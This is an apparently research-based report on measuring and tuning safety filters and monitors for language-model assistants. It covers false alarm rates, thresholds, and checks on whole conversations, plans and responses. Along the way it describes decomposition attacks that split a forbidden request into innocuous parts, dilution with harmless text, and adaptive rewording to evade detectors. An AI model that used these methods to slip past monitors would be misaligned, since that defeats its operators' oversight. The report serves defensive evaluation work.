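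The number of false alarms matters as well as their share. If the restaurant receives 1,000 messages a day, a 1 percent rate produces about ten false alarms a day. If each takes two minutes to review, one person can check them all in 20 minutes, even though a real recipe request comes only once every ten days. A service with ten million messages a day would have 100,000 false alarms at the same rate, enough work for more than 400 full-time reviewers.

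A second stage reduces this load. Suppose a quick classifier escalates 5 percent of harmless queries and 90 percent of harmful ones, and a slower model then flags 2 percent of the harmless queries it receives and 90 percent of the harmful ones. The overall false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent, and the overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The company has to measure the 2 percent on escalated queries rather than ordinary ones, because the harmless queries that the quick classifier wrongly escalated are likely to be harder than average.

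### Rates measured on real traffic

Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how much the false positive rate can change during development. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A later version covering the same weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74 percent. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, a version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, over the unguarded model. Anthropic said in its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* that this increase was not statistically significant.

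Anthropic reduced the false alarms partly by resetting the thresholds and partly by writing a much longer list of harmless topics, from which a language model generated training examples. In a separate test, including data from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40 percent. Better harmless examples can therefore raise recall too, because they let the operator lower the threshold without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

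The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has two stages. A probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score for an escalated exchange is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Anthropic ran the system on traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a new system usually scores live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic explains in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because it escalates queries instead of refusing them.

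Anthropic's summary presents the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be lower. The comparison with 0.38 percent probably overstates the improvement, because the paper's own build of the earlier system refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The versions ran in different periods and protected different models, so small differences between these rates are hard to interpret.

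Such low rates are easier to reach with a narrow target. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a general-purpose guard for text and images, reports that its variants blocked an average of 3.69 to 5.05 percent of real harmless text queries, fewer than two versions of Qwen3Guard did. Anthropic's rates came from different traffic, but the gap between them and PGuard's is large enough to matter to a company choosing between a general guard and a classifier trained to detect one forbidden aim.

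*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 used the same language model throughout and set every filter to its strictest level. The team finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the platforms may have changed since. The test had 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had all worked before. The last column applies the measured rates to traffic in which one query in 10,000 is harmful.

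| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Share of flags correct at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% | 0.07% |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Its strictest setting makes sense only if missed attacks are extremely harmful.

Code review requests caused all seven false alarms on Platforms 1 and 2. On Platform 3 they caused 25 of the 131, and mathematics questions caused another 95. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 suggests that the filters mistake certain keywords or formats in code for attacks. The restaurant could have the same problem with spreadsheet formulas, even in messages that have nothing to do with the sauce. Some of the article's numbers conflict. It reports 51 missed jailbreaks for Platform 1 in one place, but 65 blocked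 out of 123 would leave 58. The large differences between the platforms don't depend on such errors.

These rates all come from single prompts or ordinary conversations. None of the studies reports a separate rate for harmless compound queries.

### Who gets the false alarms

A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 1 percent of the restaurant's messages are about allergies, and the filter wrongly flags 10 percent of those and nothing else. The overall false positive rate is only 0.1 percent, but one in ten guests with an allergy question has trouble getting an answer.

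People with legitimate questions about medicine, security or safety are prone to false alarms because their questions share a topic with the forbidden ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* provides the clearest figures. On 1,000 harmless chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4 percent in addition to the 3.6 percent that the model itself refused. These additional blocks were about nine times as frequent as on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a doctoral-level test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some false alarms came from limited understanding of chemistry.

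Biologists had a similar experience with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected many false positives for legitimate biology users and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

How much a false alarm harms the user depends on what the application does next. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's own apps had the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answer flagged prompts. Developers who used Fable 5 through its API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. The restaurant could similarly send flagged messages to staff, so the allergic guest would wait a few minutes but still get an answer.

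People who write long messages with many parts are the other group at risk of false alarms, whatever they write about. If a manager sends 20 harmless messages a day and each fits in one window with a 0.1 percent false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is about 2 percent. If each message has 19 windows and a total false positive rate of 1.9 percent per message, the chance is about 32 percent.

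A false alarm on one part of a compound query can also block the others. A guest who asks about opening hours, parking and allergens in one message may get no answers because the allergen question was flagged. The guest could avoid this by splitting the message, but has no way to know which part caused the problem.

Text that the user did not write can also trigger the filter. Anthropic tells users of its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. For the restaurant's assistant, this could include a kitchen manual page that contains the forbidden recipe, even when the user asked about something else on the page.

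### Choosing the threshold

Whether to lower the threshold depends on how rare harmful queries are and what each kind of error costs. With π again the harmful share of traffic, let ΔR be the increase in recall and ΔF the increase in the false positive rate. Let m be the cost of missing a harmful query and c the cost of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

π · ΔR · m > (1 − π) · ΔF · c.

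Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 60 to 80 percent and the false positive rate from 0.1 to 1 percent. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, a million queries produce 20 more correct flags and about 9,000 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if missing one recipe request harms the company more than 450 false alarms do. That might be true if a false alarm only sends the message to a slower model, but it is much less likely if a false alarm leaves the allergic guest without an answer.

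The same comparison explains why Anthropic accepts more false alarms for dangerous subjects. Anthropic says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Few companies can put exact values on m and c, but they can instead set limits on false alarms and choose the threshold with the highest recall within them. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a separate limit for each kind of harmless text. The system could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On single-turn WildChat queries, the total false positive rate could be at most 5 percent. A restaurant could set one limit for all messages, another for allergy questions and a third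 for messages with more than ten parts, so that a high rate in one group is not missed when the overall rate is low.

Maximising F1 on a test set is a poor way to choose, because F1 depends on how many harmful examples the test set contains. Take a set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless queries, and two possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the test set | Share of flags correct at 1 in 10,000 |
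|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.2% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 0.89 | 7.4% |

The low threshold has the better F1, although it would produce about 50 times as many false alarms in real traffic. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one input filter, similarly warns that the threshold with the best F1 need not lead to the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate. It also found that testing on only one set of harmful prompts can make the choice of threshold look easy. At almost every threshold, few of the harmful prompts in AdvBench got an answer, but the share answered in the unsafe half of XSTest rose substantially as the threshold became more permissive.

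The refusal rate at a given threshold can also change when the traffic changes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two systems with thresholds set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. In production, they refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent of traffic. The rate can therefore differ by a factor of more than two even between two sources of general chat, and a restaurant's messages resemble neither.

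Updating the protected model is another reason to re-measure a classifier that uses that model's internal states. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if its false positives at least double after an update, or fall by at least half. A fall counts as damage because the probe may have stopped flagging harmful messages too. The restaurant could use the same limits to decide when to retest its filter, for example if the filter used to flag ten harmless messages a day and suddenly flags 25, or three.

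### A test for compound queries

The test that the restaurant needs for its own filter has five steps:

1. Collect harmful compound queries, keeping embedded requests and distributed intent in separate groups.
2. Write a benign control for each one, with the same topic and the same number of parts.
3. Make versions that vary in the number of parts and in the share of harmless parts.
4. Choose the threshold on a separate set of harmless messages, then leave it unchanged.
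5. For each version, report recall on the harmful queries and the false positive rate on the controls, along with the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

Embedded requests and queries with distributed intent need separate recall figures because a combined figure depends on how many of each the tester writes. For example, a part-by-part classifier might catch 90 percent of embedded requests and none of the queries with distributed intent. If the test had nine embedded requests for every query with distributed intent, the classifier's overall recall would be 81 percent.

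The test set should include polite and indirect requests. Karne used 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of directness with the same intent. At a 1 percent false positive rate, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of the bluntest versions and 15 percent of the most indirect ones. A test made up of blunt requests like "Give me the secret recipe" would therefore overstate recall.

A good control differs from the harmful query in purpose, and its text shows the difference. For the three jar questions, a control could be "What is in the red jar? Does it contain nuts? How long does it keep after opening?" It also asks three things about the jar, but the answers don't reveal how to cook the sauce. If the cook in training asks exactly the same three questions as the harmful query, her query can't serve as a control, because a filter that reads only the message can't tell identical texts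 apart. The company has to settle that case by policy, for example by letting logged-in staff ask about recipes.

Controls, which are harmless requests on the same topic as harmful ones, can give a very different false-alarm rate from a standard set of harmless prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes, found that probes that rarely blocked harmless prompts on one benchmark did not do as well on controls. With thresholds set on other data, its main probes blocked most of the controls. The company needs both rates, because the rate on controls is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary traffic, where few guests write anything so close to a recipe request.

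Testers must choose the threshold using data that is not in the final test. Otherwise they can pick the value that happens to work best on the test messages, and the reported result will be too good. All versions of a request should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier cannot score well just by recognising a request it was trained on.

With the threshold fixed, splitting queries into more parts can raise both recall and false alarms. Suppose recall rises from 30 percent on three-part queries to 45 percent on 12-part ones, while the false positive rate on the controls rises from 5 to 25 percent. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the AUC falls from about 0.79 to 0.65, so the classifier has become worse at telling harmful queries from controls, even though recall went up.

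Results from Karne for the most indirect requests show how far recall estimated with the bell-curve formula can be from measured recall.

| Guard | AUC | Estimated recall at 1% false positives | Measured recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 6% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 19% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 21% | 59% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 56% | 54% |

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard have almost the same AUC, but one caught about 50% more than the other. The formula's estimate was close for WildGuard but much too low for the other three models. Recall estimated from an AUC can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

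### How many harmless messages the test needs

A filter that raises no false alarm in a test may still have a substantial false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarm in n independent harmless queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless queries, its true false alarm rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1 percent therefore requires about 3,000 harmless queries with no false alarms. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a detector that flags none of them can be shown only to have a rate of at most about 1.2 percent.

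If some false alarms occur, the same claim needs a larger test:

| False alarms in the test | Upper limit on the rate | Harmless queries needed to claim 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,750 |

In a comparison by Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, Platform 1 blocked one of 1,000 harmless prompts. Its measured false alarm rate is 0.1 percent, but the upper confidence limit is about 0.47 percent.

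A filter that meets the claimed limit can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true false alarm rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 queries. The company should plan for a larger sample unless it expects the true rate to be far below the limit.

The formula assumes independent queries from the traffic that the filter will handle. Three thousand messages written from 50 templates provide much less evidence than 3,000 messages from different guests, because one template can cause 60 false alarms or none. Windows don't count as separate queries, so 158 messages with 19 windows each are still a sample of 158. The restaurant could collect 3,000 real messages in three days, but it should spread them over several weeks to include weekends and menu changes. Someone has to read the flagged messages before counting them as false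 alarms, because a few may be real recipe requests.

Choosing a threshold requires a large sample for the same reason. If the filter should flag a share F of n harmless queries, the threshold depends on the nF highest scores, and the resulting rate has a relative error of roughly 1/√(nF). With 10,000 queries and a target of 1 percent, the threshold depends on 100 queries and the error is about 10 percent of the target. With 3,000 queries and a target of 0.1 percent, it depends on three queries and the error is about 58 percent. Karne set thresholds under the first, more reliable conditions, using harmless WildChat prompts.

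*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, set its thresholds using only 71 harmless instructions, so each threshold depended on the one or two that scored highest. When the guards flagged one or two of the 71, they let the instruction through and the robot completed the task in 50 to 90 percent of the runs with implied harm. When they flagged seven (9.9 percent), the range fell to 13 to 62 percent. At that setting, one guard also flagged 13 of the study's 51 harmless controls, about 25 percent.

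## Giving the check more to read: conversations, histories, plans and responses

If a cook in training and a recipe thief type the same three jar questions, a check can only tell them apart using information outside the message, such as their earlier questions. Stronger checks use some of this information. They require more computation than an n-gram list or a small classifier, and researchers have tested most of them on conversations or streams of separate requests, so the results only partly apply to compound queries.

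### One message or the whole conversation

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues measures how much a monitor gains from context. It uses 582 harmful tasks, already split into requests in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, and 583 harmless multi-step tasks of the same form. Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, acted as the agent that carried out each request in turn, and also simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. The harmful conversations average about 30 messages.

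Each monitor is a language model that rates messages for suspicion from 1 to 10, and it flags a conversation if any rating reaches the threshold. Pramod and colleagues allow a false positive rate of 10 percent, and most monitors could not have met a much stricter limit. At 2 percent, five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations received the highest score.

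The table compares five versions of the Gemma monitor on the split requests.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message | The assistant's action | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The assistant's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall intention of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% |
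| Quotes that another call picks out of the conversation | How suspicious the assistant's conduct is | 0.953 | 93.2% |
| The user's messages and the tool results so far | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% |

Adding the earlier conversation while still judging the assistant's action raised recall from 78.4 to 94.3 percent. Asking about the overall intention instead of the action added only 1.3 points, so most of the gain came from context. Gemma both generated and monitored these conversations, but Qwen3.6, which did not generate them, gained about as much.

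The version without the assistant's replies is the closest to a filter that reads a whole compound query, although such a filter would also lack tool results. This version's recall was nearly as high as that of the monitors that read everything, which is good evidence that a model can detect the aim of a split request by reading the user's side as a whole.

The restaurant should still expect lower recall on the jar questions. A single message in this benchmark gave an AUC of 0.904, while the fine-tuned guard in the study by Brown and colleagues reached only 0.76 on single parts. Many of the agent's steps therefore look suspicious without any context, unlike a question such as "How long do the cooks heat it?"

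### Model size, guard models and harmless interruptions

Pramod and colleagues repeated the comparison with four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. These figures leave out the conversations with added harmless requests.

| Parameters | AUC, one message | AUC, whole conversation | Recall, one message | Recall, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.863 | 0.941 | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| 4 billion | 0.897 | 0.961 | 73.0% | 94.3% |
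| 9 billion | 0.897 | 0.957 | 69.7% | 96.5% |
| 27 billion | 0.930 | 0.963 | 83.6% | 96.9% |

The smallest model did better with the whole conversation than the largest did with one message, so a company with a limited budget should give a small model more text before paying for a bigger one.

More text has its own cost, because a monitor that rereads the conversation at every new message processes the early messages many times. For N messages of ℓ tokens each, it reads

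ℓ · N(N + 1)/2 tokens.

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each new message processes 46,500 tokens over 30 messages of 100 tokens each, compared with 3,000 for a monitor that reads each message once. A compound query avoids this repetition because the filter can read it in one pass.

Guard models also did well when they received the conversation so far. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 and a recall of 83.4 percent with its standard categories, and 0.928 and 89.5 percent with a policy written for the benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.897 and a recall of 69.3 percent.

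The Qwen3Guard result looks inconsistent with *AgentHazard*, where no version of that guard flagged more than 17 percent of the joined plans. The tasks differ, and the guards here also read the agent's replies and tool results. The threshold is another likely reason, because Pramod and colleagues set their own threshold on the guard's probability of an unsafe verdict, which let them use the whole 10 percent allowance. A company that uses only a guard's yes-or-no verdict may miss harmful queries that the guard scored as fairly likely to be unsafe.

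To test dilution, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with a probability of one half, which lengthened the conversations to an average of 42 messages. Recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points across the Gemma monitors, and the AUC changed by at most 0.012. However, with at most one harmless request per gap, the dilution was much lighter than the one harmful message in 100 or 400 that Brown and colleagues used. The test also compared the longer harmful conversations with harmless ones that had no insertions, so the extra length may have given the monitors more chances to flag the harmful conversations.

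### Flags that come too early, and flags on refused requests

A monitor can have high recall and still flag harmful conversations at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked a harm window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first commitment to a harmful act to the tool call that carries out the final aim. The Gemma monitor that judged overall intention placed its first flag inside this window in only 17 percent of harmful conversations, even at the most favourable threshold within the 10 percent limit. With a threshold fixed in advance on separate harmless conversations, the share was 4 percent, and the first flag came too early in 89 percent of the conversations.

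Some of these flags counted as early only because the window opens with a message from the assistant, and the monitor often flagged the user's request just before it. Restricting flags to the assistant's messages raised the share inside the window from 17 to 41 percent. Flagging the user's request would not be a drawback for a filter on incoming messages, which is supposed to act on requests.

Of 21 other early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected, 18 were on preparatory steps such as drafting or searching, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis in the text. A filter for compound queries doesn't have to wait for later parts, but it can make the same kind of mistake. If it treats "What is in the red jar?" as preparation for stealing the recipe, it will also flag the guest who asks because of a nut allergy.

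Pramod and colleagues also copied 548 harmful conversations, changing each copy so that the assistant refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judge the assistant's action flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these copies, usually because of an earlier message and rarely because of the refusal. The Gemma monitor that judged overall intention flagged about 95 percent of the copies and gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10, because a refusal that names the danger seems to confirm it.

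Whether these are false alarms depends on the monitor's purpose. Pramod and colleagues count them as false alarms because the agent does no harm, although they concede that the user's request still gives grounds for suspicion. Flagging a refused attempt is correct if the restaurant wants to know who is after the recipe, but if it only wants to keep the recipe secret, reviewers would spend time on conversations in which the assistant had already refused.

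### TwinGate and its store of past requests

A monitor that follows a conversation needs to know which messages came from the same person. TwinGate, the defence by Sun and colleagues, works without names or session numbers by comparing every new request with requests from everybody. It handles each request in five steps:

1. Two small encoders turn the request into two embeddings. An unmodified encoder represents its literal meaning, and a specially trained one represents the harmful aim it might serve.
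2. The system compares the literal embedding with those of past requests. If the closest match exceeds a similarity threshold, the new request inherits the verdict on the old one.
3. Otherwise, the system compares the intent embedding with the stored ones and blocks the request if any similarity exceeds a second threshold.
4. If there is no match in either comparison, the request passes.
5. The system stores both embeddings and the verdict.

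Suppose a user asks "What is in the red jar?" and the store holds nothing similar, so the question passes. The user then asks for the mixing ratio. This request's literal meaning is new, but its intent embedding should be close to the first question's, so the system blocks it. A guest who later asks what is in the red jar still gets an answer, because the system reuses its verdict on the first question.

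The intent encoder learns from requests that Sun and colleagues grouped by harmful aim. For each harmful request i in a training batch, it minimises

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ)],

where P(i) contains the other requests in the batch with the same aim, p runs over P(i), j runs over every request except i, z is an embedding and τ is the same kind of constant as in the loss that Liao and colleagues used. The loss pulls requests with the same harmful aim together. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful ones without pulling them towards each other. A version that clustered both kinds alike did much worse.

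The training groups also contain the complete harmful request. "What is in the red jar?" and "How long do the cooks heat it?" have little in common, but both relate to a request for the sauce recipe, so the encoder can learn to place them near that request. Leaving out the complete requests made detection substantially worse.

### How well TwinGate worked, and for whom

Sun and colleagues collected 8,681 harmful aims, more than 250,000 harmless aims and about 604,000 unrelated harmless queries. The same three models split both the harmful and the harmless aims into parts, so the encoder could not tell the two apart by recognising a model's style. The test set contained a tenth of the aims, including about 870 harmful ones. TwinGate had a recall above 0.76 at a false positive rate below 0.2 percent.

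The recall is measured per aim, and an aim counts as caught if the system blocks any one of its parts. The false positive rate is measured per request, so people who send many requests get more false positives. Catching an aim also doesn't always prevent it. In one test, the first block came on average at the 2.65th request, after the user had received about 1.65 answers, so a knowledgeable user who needed only two facts would sometimes already have them.

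At the same false positive rate, Llama Guard 3 and a model fine-tuned to recognise intent in single requests detected far fewer aims than TwinGate. A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent messages had competitive recall, but its false positive rate was above 10 percent, nearly 100 times that of TwinGate at the same recall. Part of TwinGate's advantage comes from the design of the test. Its encoder was trained on data from the same collection, and the window monitor was built to follow one user's session, whereas the test stream mixed requests from many sources. Leaving one of the three splitting models out of the training data lowered TwinGate's results only slightly, which is better evidence that it learned more than patterns specific to those models.

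Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. An automated attack succeeded about 99 percent of the time without TwinGate and 9 percent with it. The rate rose to 16 percent when another model reworded the parts, and to 18 percent when the attacker had full access to the encoder. Further attempts didn't help, because failed attempts also enter the store and make later ones easier to recognise.

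In one of these tests, which comes close to a compound query, the attacker put harmful material among harmless text in the same request, sometimes using enough harmless text to fill the available input. The attacks succeeded between 2 and 10 percent of the time, and the false positive rate stayed near 0.2 percent. Diluting the harmful material did not defeat the encoder, at least when it had a store of related requests to compare against.

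Without that store, TwinGate offers little protection against a compound query. Sun and colleagues accept that the first part of a split request will pass, since nothing related precedes it. If all three jar questions arrive in one message, the first part contains the whole attack. The company would have to split the query and submit the questions one after another, so that the second or third could match the first. Sun and colleagues did not test this.

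### The privacy cost of the store

TwinGate has to store requests from people who have done nothing wrong. A graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory holds the embeddings of about 6 million requests. That is about an hour of traffic at TwinGate's top speed of 1,700 requests a second, or more than 16 years of traffic for a restaurant that gets 1,000 messages a day.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping user data indefinitely conflicts with privacy principles. They merge similar embeddings and discard those that have gone unmatched the longest. Detection held up well when the store was a quarter the size of the traffic, declined noticeably at 15 percent and became much worse at 10 percent. But every match renews a merged embedding, so a popular topic could stay in the store indefinitely. If the company promised guests that it would erase their messages after 30 days, it would need a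 separate deletion date. It also could not easily remove one guest's data on request, because the store has no names.

Leaving out names can also lead to one person being blocked because of another's question. Suppose an allergic guest asks what is in the red jar, and an hour later a new cook asks for the ratio. TwinGate may block the cook because of the guest's question, and it will then block later requests that closely resemble the cook's. The measured false positive rate suggests that such collisions are rare in broad chat traffic, but they would probably be more common in a restaurant, where messages cover far fewer subjects. If the company has staff and guest accounts, it can avoid this problem by keeping a separate history for each account, such as the buffer of suspicious messages that Brown and colleagues tested.

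### Checking the plan before the assistant acts

An assistant's plan for a single request can reveal more than the request's wording. Many agent systems use one model to divide a request into steps and other models to carry them out. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, 2026) found that in 10 of 14 scenarios, one ordinary-sounding business request led to a plan that broke company policy, even though every step passed the safety classifiers.

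The proposed remedy is a plan-level verifier, which runs once, after the planning model has written the plan and before any step begins. A language model with about 7 billion parameters receives all the steps together and returns a verdict of safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the verdict is unsafe, the model must cite the policy clause that the combined steps would violate. Fixed rules also track data through the plan and flag data leaving the company, retrieval of more data than the task needs, automatic deployment, and combinations of individually harmless fields that together identify a person.

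The rule about combined fields fits the sauce problem well. To answer the jar questions, the restaurant's assistant has to look up the contents, the ratio and the heating time in the kitchen manual. The message doesn't contain the word "sauce", but the manual page is about the sauce. The company could forbid any plan that retrieves more than one of these facts for a guest, however the guest words the questions and however many questions about opening hours surround them. The allergic guest would still get an answer, since that guest needs only the contents. The rule works only if the manual's records are clear enough for a program to identify which facts belong to the recipe.

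Ahad and colleagues report that the verifier and the rules together detected all 10 confirmed attacks with no false positives. But they counted a scenario as a confirmed attack only if the verifier labeled the plan unsafe, so the detection rate had to be 100%. If the verifier had missed a real violation in one of the other four scenarios, they would have recorded a failed attack rather than a missed detection.

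The 14 scenarios also can't be used to measure the false positive rate, because they are attempts to produce harmful plans. The researchers measured it on eight harmless controls that they wrote themselves. The verifier raised no false alarms on these, but even if the eight cases are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. The verifier also approved five policy-compliant plans that another judge had wrongly flagged. Counting those lowers the upper limit only to about 21 percent.

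A stronger reason than these numbers to check whole plans is that scoring steps one at a time, like taking the maximum of part scores, misses a harmful aim that no single step reveals. Ahad and colleagues argue that even a better step-by-step classifier could not close this gap. That holds only when the steps show no trace of the aim, and the results on single parts suggest that many real splits do leave traces.

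### Reading the response

Unlike an input filter, a check on the response can read the answers to the three jar questions. Together they form the recipe, which largely reverses the split that hid the aim in the questions. By contrast, the reply to the allergic guest contains only a list of ingredients. A classifier or a larger model can also catch paraphrases, which the n-gram comparison with the kitchen manual misses.

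The evidence that responses improve the detection of split requests is mixed. Pramod and colleagues compared two similar prompts. On Gemma, the prompt that read only the user's messages and tool results had an AUC of 0.945, while the one that also read the assistant's messages and judged its latest action had an AUC of 0.911. On Qwen3.6 the two were almost equal, at 0.966 and 0.964. In these conversations, a monitor could already identify the aim by reading the user's requests together. The jar questions reveal less, so their answers may help more, but there is no measurement of this.

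Responses matter much more for detecting prompt injection. The Gemma monitor had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing, when it judged the overall intention of the conversation, and 0.985 when it judged the assistant's action. The harmless conversations in that test also contained planted instructions, but the assistant ignored them, so only its behaviour separated the two groups. A restaurant assistant that opens emails from suppliers would also need a check on its actions.

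The main drawback of checking responses is timing. If the application shows the reply word by word, a guest may have the contents and the ratio before the check has enough text to recognise a recipe. The company can delay every reply until the check finishes, or only those that draw on the sauce page. A response check also needs its own dilution test, since three facts about the sauce may be spread among ten paragraphs about parking and opening hours.

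### Large models as judges

A large general model is the most flexible check, because the company can describe the forbidden aim in ordinary language. It is more likely than a small classifier to connect the jar questions with the sauce, especially if the company states in the model's instructions that the sauce is kept in a red jar.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make such a judge better. Pramod and colleagues tested four prompts with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. On Gemma, reasoning made the output 49 to 80 times as long and raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUC with every prompt. Another prompt had the monitor list up to five possible goals of the user, with a probability of harm for each. On Gemma, it achieved a higher AUC than a plain prompt (0.960 against 0.945) but slightly lower recall.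 Asking for the user's possible goals helped less than the results of Liao and colleagues might suggest, possibly because the tasks were already easy to recognise.

Coarse scores are a more serious limitation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a single whole-number score. With a threshold of 9, the version that judged overall intention flagged 13.7 percent of harmless conversations. With a threshold of 10, it flagged none of about 130, but its recall was only 54.9 percent, and there was no setting in between. Averaging several samples gives finer steps at several times the cost, but doesn't help if the model gives many harmless messages the top score every time.

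A judge can also fail without any error message. When Pramod and colleagues left Qwen3.6's reasoning mode on, the model hit its output limit before giving a score, and the program recorded the lowest value. With one prompt, the AUC was 0.500, compared with 0.967 when the mode was off. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, so a company can spot this by counting the distinct scores in its logs, even without labelled examples.

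Requiring a judge to give a reason that somebody can check may reduce false alarms. In the study by Ahad and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter judge with a scoring rubric flagged all 14 scenarios but also 36 percent of the policy-compliant versions. The verifier that had to cite a violated clause flagged none of the compliant versions. The two judges were different models, so the citation requirement may not explain the whole difference. For the restaurant, a judge that has to name the protected fact and the parts of the query that seek it would at least give staff a reason they could check.

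### Which check runs first

The n-gram check should run first, on the whole incoming message, because it takes the least compute. A small classifier then scores both the whole query and each part. Neither check alone should trigger a refusal.

If either check flags a query, the whole query goes to a larger judge, along with the written policy and, if the user has an account, their most suspicious earlier messages. If the judge finds a harmful aim, the assistant can answer the parts about the menu and the spreadsheet and pass the rest to staff. Uncertain cases can also go to staff. The plan rule and the comparison with the kitchen manual should run on every query that reaches the sauce page, flagged or not, because they depend on what the assistant retrieves and take little compute.

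A judge that receives only flagged queries can't recover what the quick checks miss. Let u be the share of harmful queries that the quick checks flag, J the judge's recall on the queries it receives, and t the share of unflagged harmful queries that reach the judge by another route. The overall recall is

R = J · (u + (1 − u) · t).

Suppose the quick checks flag 40 percent of queries with distributed intent, and the judge detects 90 percent of the harmful queries it receives. If the judge receives only flagged queries, recall is 36 percent, and even a perfect judge would raise it only to 40 percent. If another route sends the judge 70 percent of the unflagged harmful queries, recall rises to about 74 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, since queries that a classifier misses are likely to be harder for the judge as well.

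The other route should depend on the query's structure or the information it involves, because its suspicion score was too low to flag it. The company could send the judge every message that asks three or more questions about the same item or whose answer needs more than one fact from the sauce page. If that covers 3 percent of 1,000 harmless messages a day, the judge would check 30 more messages daily. At a false positive rate of 2 percent on those messages, staff would see about four extra false alarms a week.

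To find out what still gets through, the company should regularly send its test set of compound queries through the live system and record which check, if any, stops each one. It will learn more this way than by reading a random sample of unflagged messages. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none.
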